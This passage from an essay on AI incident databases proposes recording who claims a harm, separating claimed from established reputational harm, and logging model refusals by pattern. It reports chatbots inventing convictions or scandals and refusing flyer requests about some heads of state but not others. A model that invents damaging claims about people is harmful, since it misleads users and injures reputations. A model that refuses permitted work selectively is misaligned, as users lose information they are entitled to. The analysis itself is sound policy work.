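Incident reports could record who claims the harm, separately from who submitted the report and who was allegedly harmed. In MINISTRY, a newspaper might submit the report, the minister might make the claim and the ministry might be the alleged victim. The OECD form would need only one more field to record this, and it should also make the field for affected stakeholders mandatory. Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to adapt the form, for example by requiring more of its criteria.

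Naming claimants can expose them. A woman who reports a fake intimate image shouldn't have to be named in a public database, so the claimant field should normally contain a category, such as "private individual" or "head of state". The entry's text needs the same caution. If its title repeats the false bribery accusation next to the mayor's name, the database spreads the accusation, and a chatbot connected to a search engine may retrieve it.

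Databases could also separate claimed harm from established harm. An entry would begin as a claim, and an editor would update it if evidence, a correction by the lab or a ruling supported or contradicted it. The main burden is labour, since someone has to follow each case for years. The Norwegian complaint about Holmen's case, for example, was still undecided after 20 months. A ruling doesn't always settle the matter either, because a court that lacks independence may find whatever the government wants. The entry should therefore name the body that made the finding and give that body's reasons.

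A stricter rule would require every reputational entry to involve a false statement of fact. It would include the invented conviction and exclude both the flyer and the accurate summary. It would also simplify the annotators' work, because they could look for a false statement before judging how much someone's reputation had suffered.

This rule has two disadvantages. It misses damaging statements that are true but misleading, such as a model's report of a mayor's conviction that leaves out the successful appeal. The rule should cover these, but not criticism that is merely "unfair". Annotators also often can't tell whether an accusation is true, especially when corruption allegations are new. They would need an option to mark the truth as undetermined, and to leave such entries out of any count of established reputational harm.

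The database would still include other serious wrongs under other categories. A leaked medical record is a privacy harm even if it is accurate, and abuse of an ethnic group is discrimination. If a model invents a scandal about a ministry, the database can record false information that harmed the users who relied on it, without treating the ministry as the victim.

Recording refusals would be the hardest change because there are so many of them. The Oversight Board's study alone contained roughly 900 refusals to write flyers and poems, considerably more than all the incidents in the AI Incident Database in June 2023. A separate entry for each would make the totals meaningless. It would be better to create one entry for each pattern and include the number of attempts and refusals. For example, one entry could cover a model that writes flyers against some heads of state but refuses the same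 request about others.

Editors would also have to exclude justified refusals. Otherwise, anyone could flood a database with complaints that a model wouldn't explain how to make a bomb. The three-part test could help them do this, but applying it takes more skill than counting injuries, and editors would sometimes disagree. Publishing conversations could also compromise privacy, for example by identifying a dissident. Labs could avoid much of that risk by publishing their own figures for refusals by subject, though outsiders would need some way to check them.

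### The case for recording everything

Someone who runs a database could object to most of these changes. Adding an entry doesn't punish anyone or remove any text. The purpose of a database is to collect evidence before anyone knows which events will matter, and strict rules would require editors to decide too early whether a statement is false or a claimant is legitimate.

Research on incident reporting supports this objection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new abilities can appear unexpectedly after a model's release and cause unanticipated kinds of incidents. Harms from general-purpose AI can also take many forms and affect many parties. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* adds that preventing harm requires understanding how it happens in practice, which real incidents can show. A narrow list of approved harms might exclude the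 events developers would have learned from.

Recording complaints broadly could even help critics of governments. If a database included every official complaint about a chatbot, researchers could see which governments complain most, what they object to and whether the models' answers later change. Informal pressure is very hard to document, so excluding the ministry's complaint because it is illegitimate would lose useful evidence.

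These are good reasons to include the complaint in the database, but they don't justify labelling it as harm. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that taxonomies are "political projects". They also expect companies to use their taxonomy to manage risk and comply with the EU AI Act, and Khan and Prithula want theirs to support numerical scores. Once a lab adjusts its filters to reduce a score, an entry affects what users can read.

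Editors could therefore keep the ministry's complaint in the database as a government's objection to an accurate answer, with no harm type unless someone identifies a person whose rights the answer violated. If the lab then weakened the answer, editors could add a linked entry for the lost information, listing users as the harmed group and the complaint as a possible cause.
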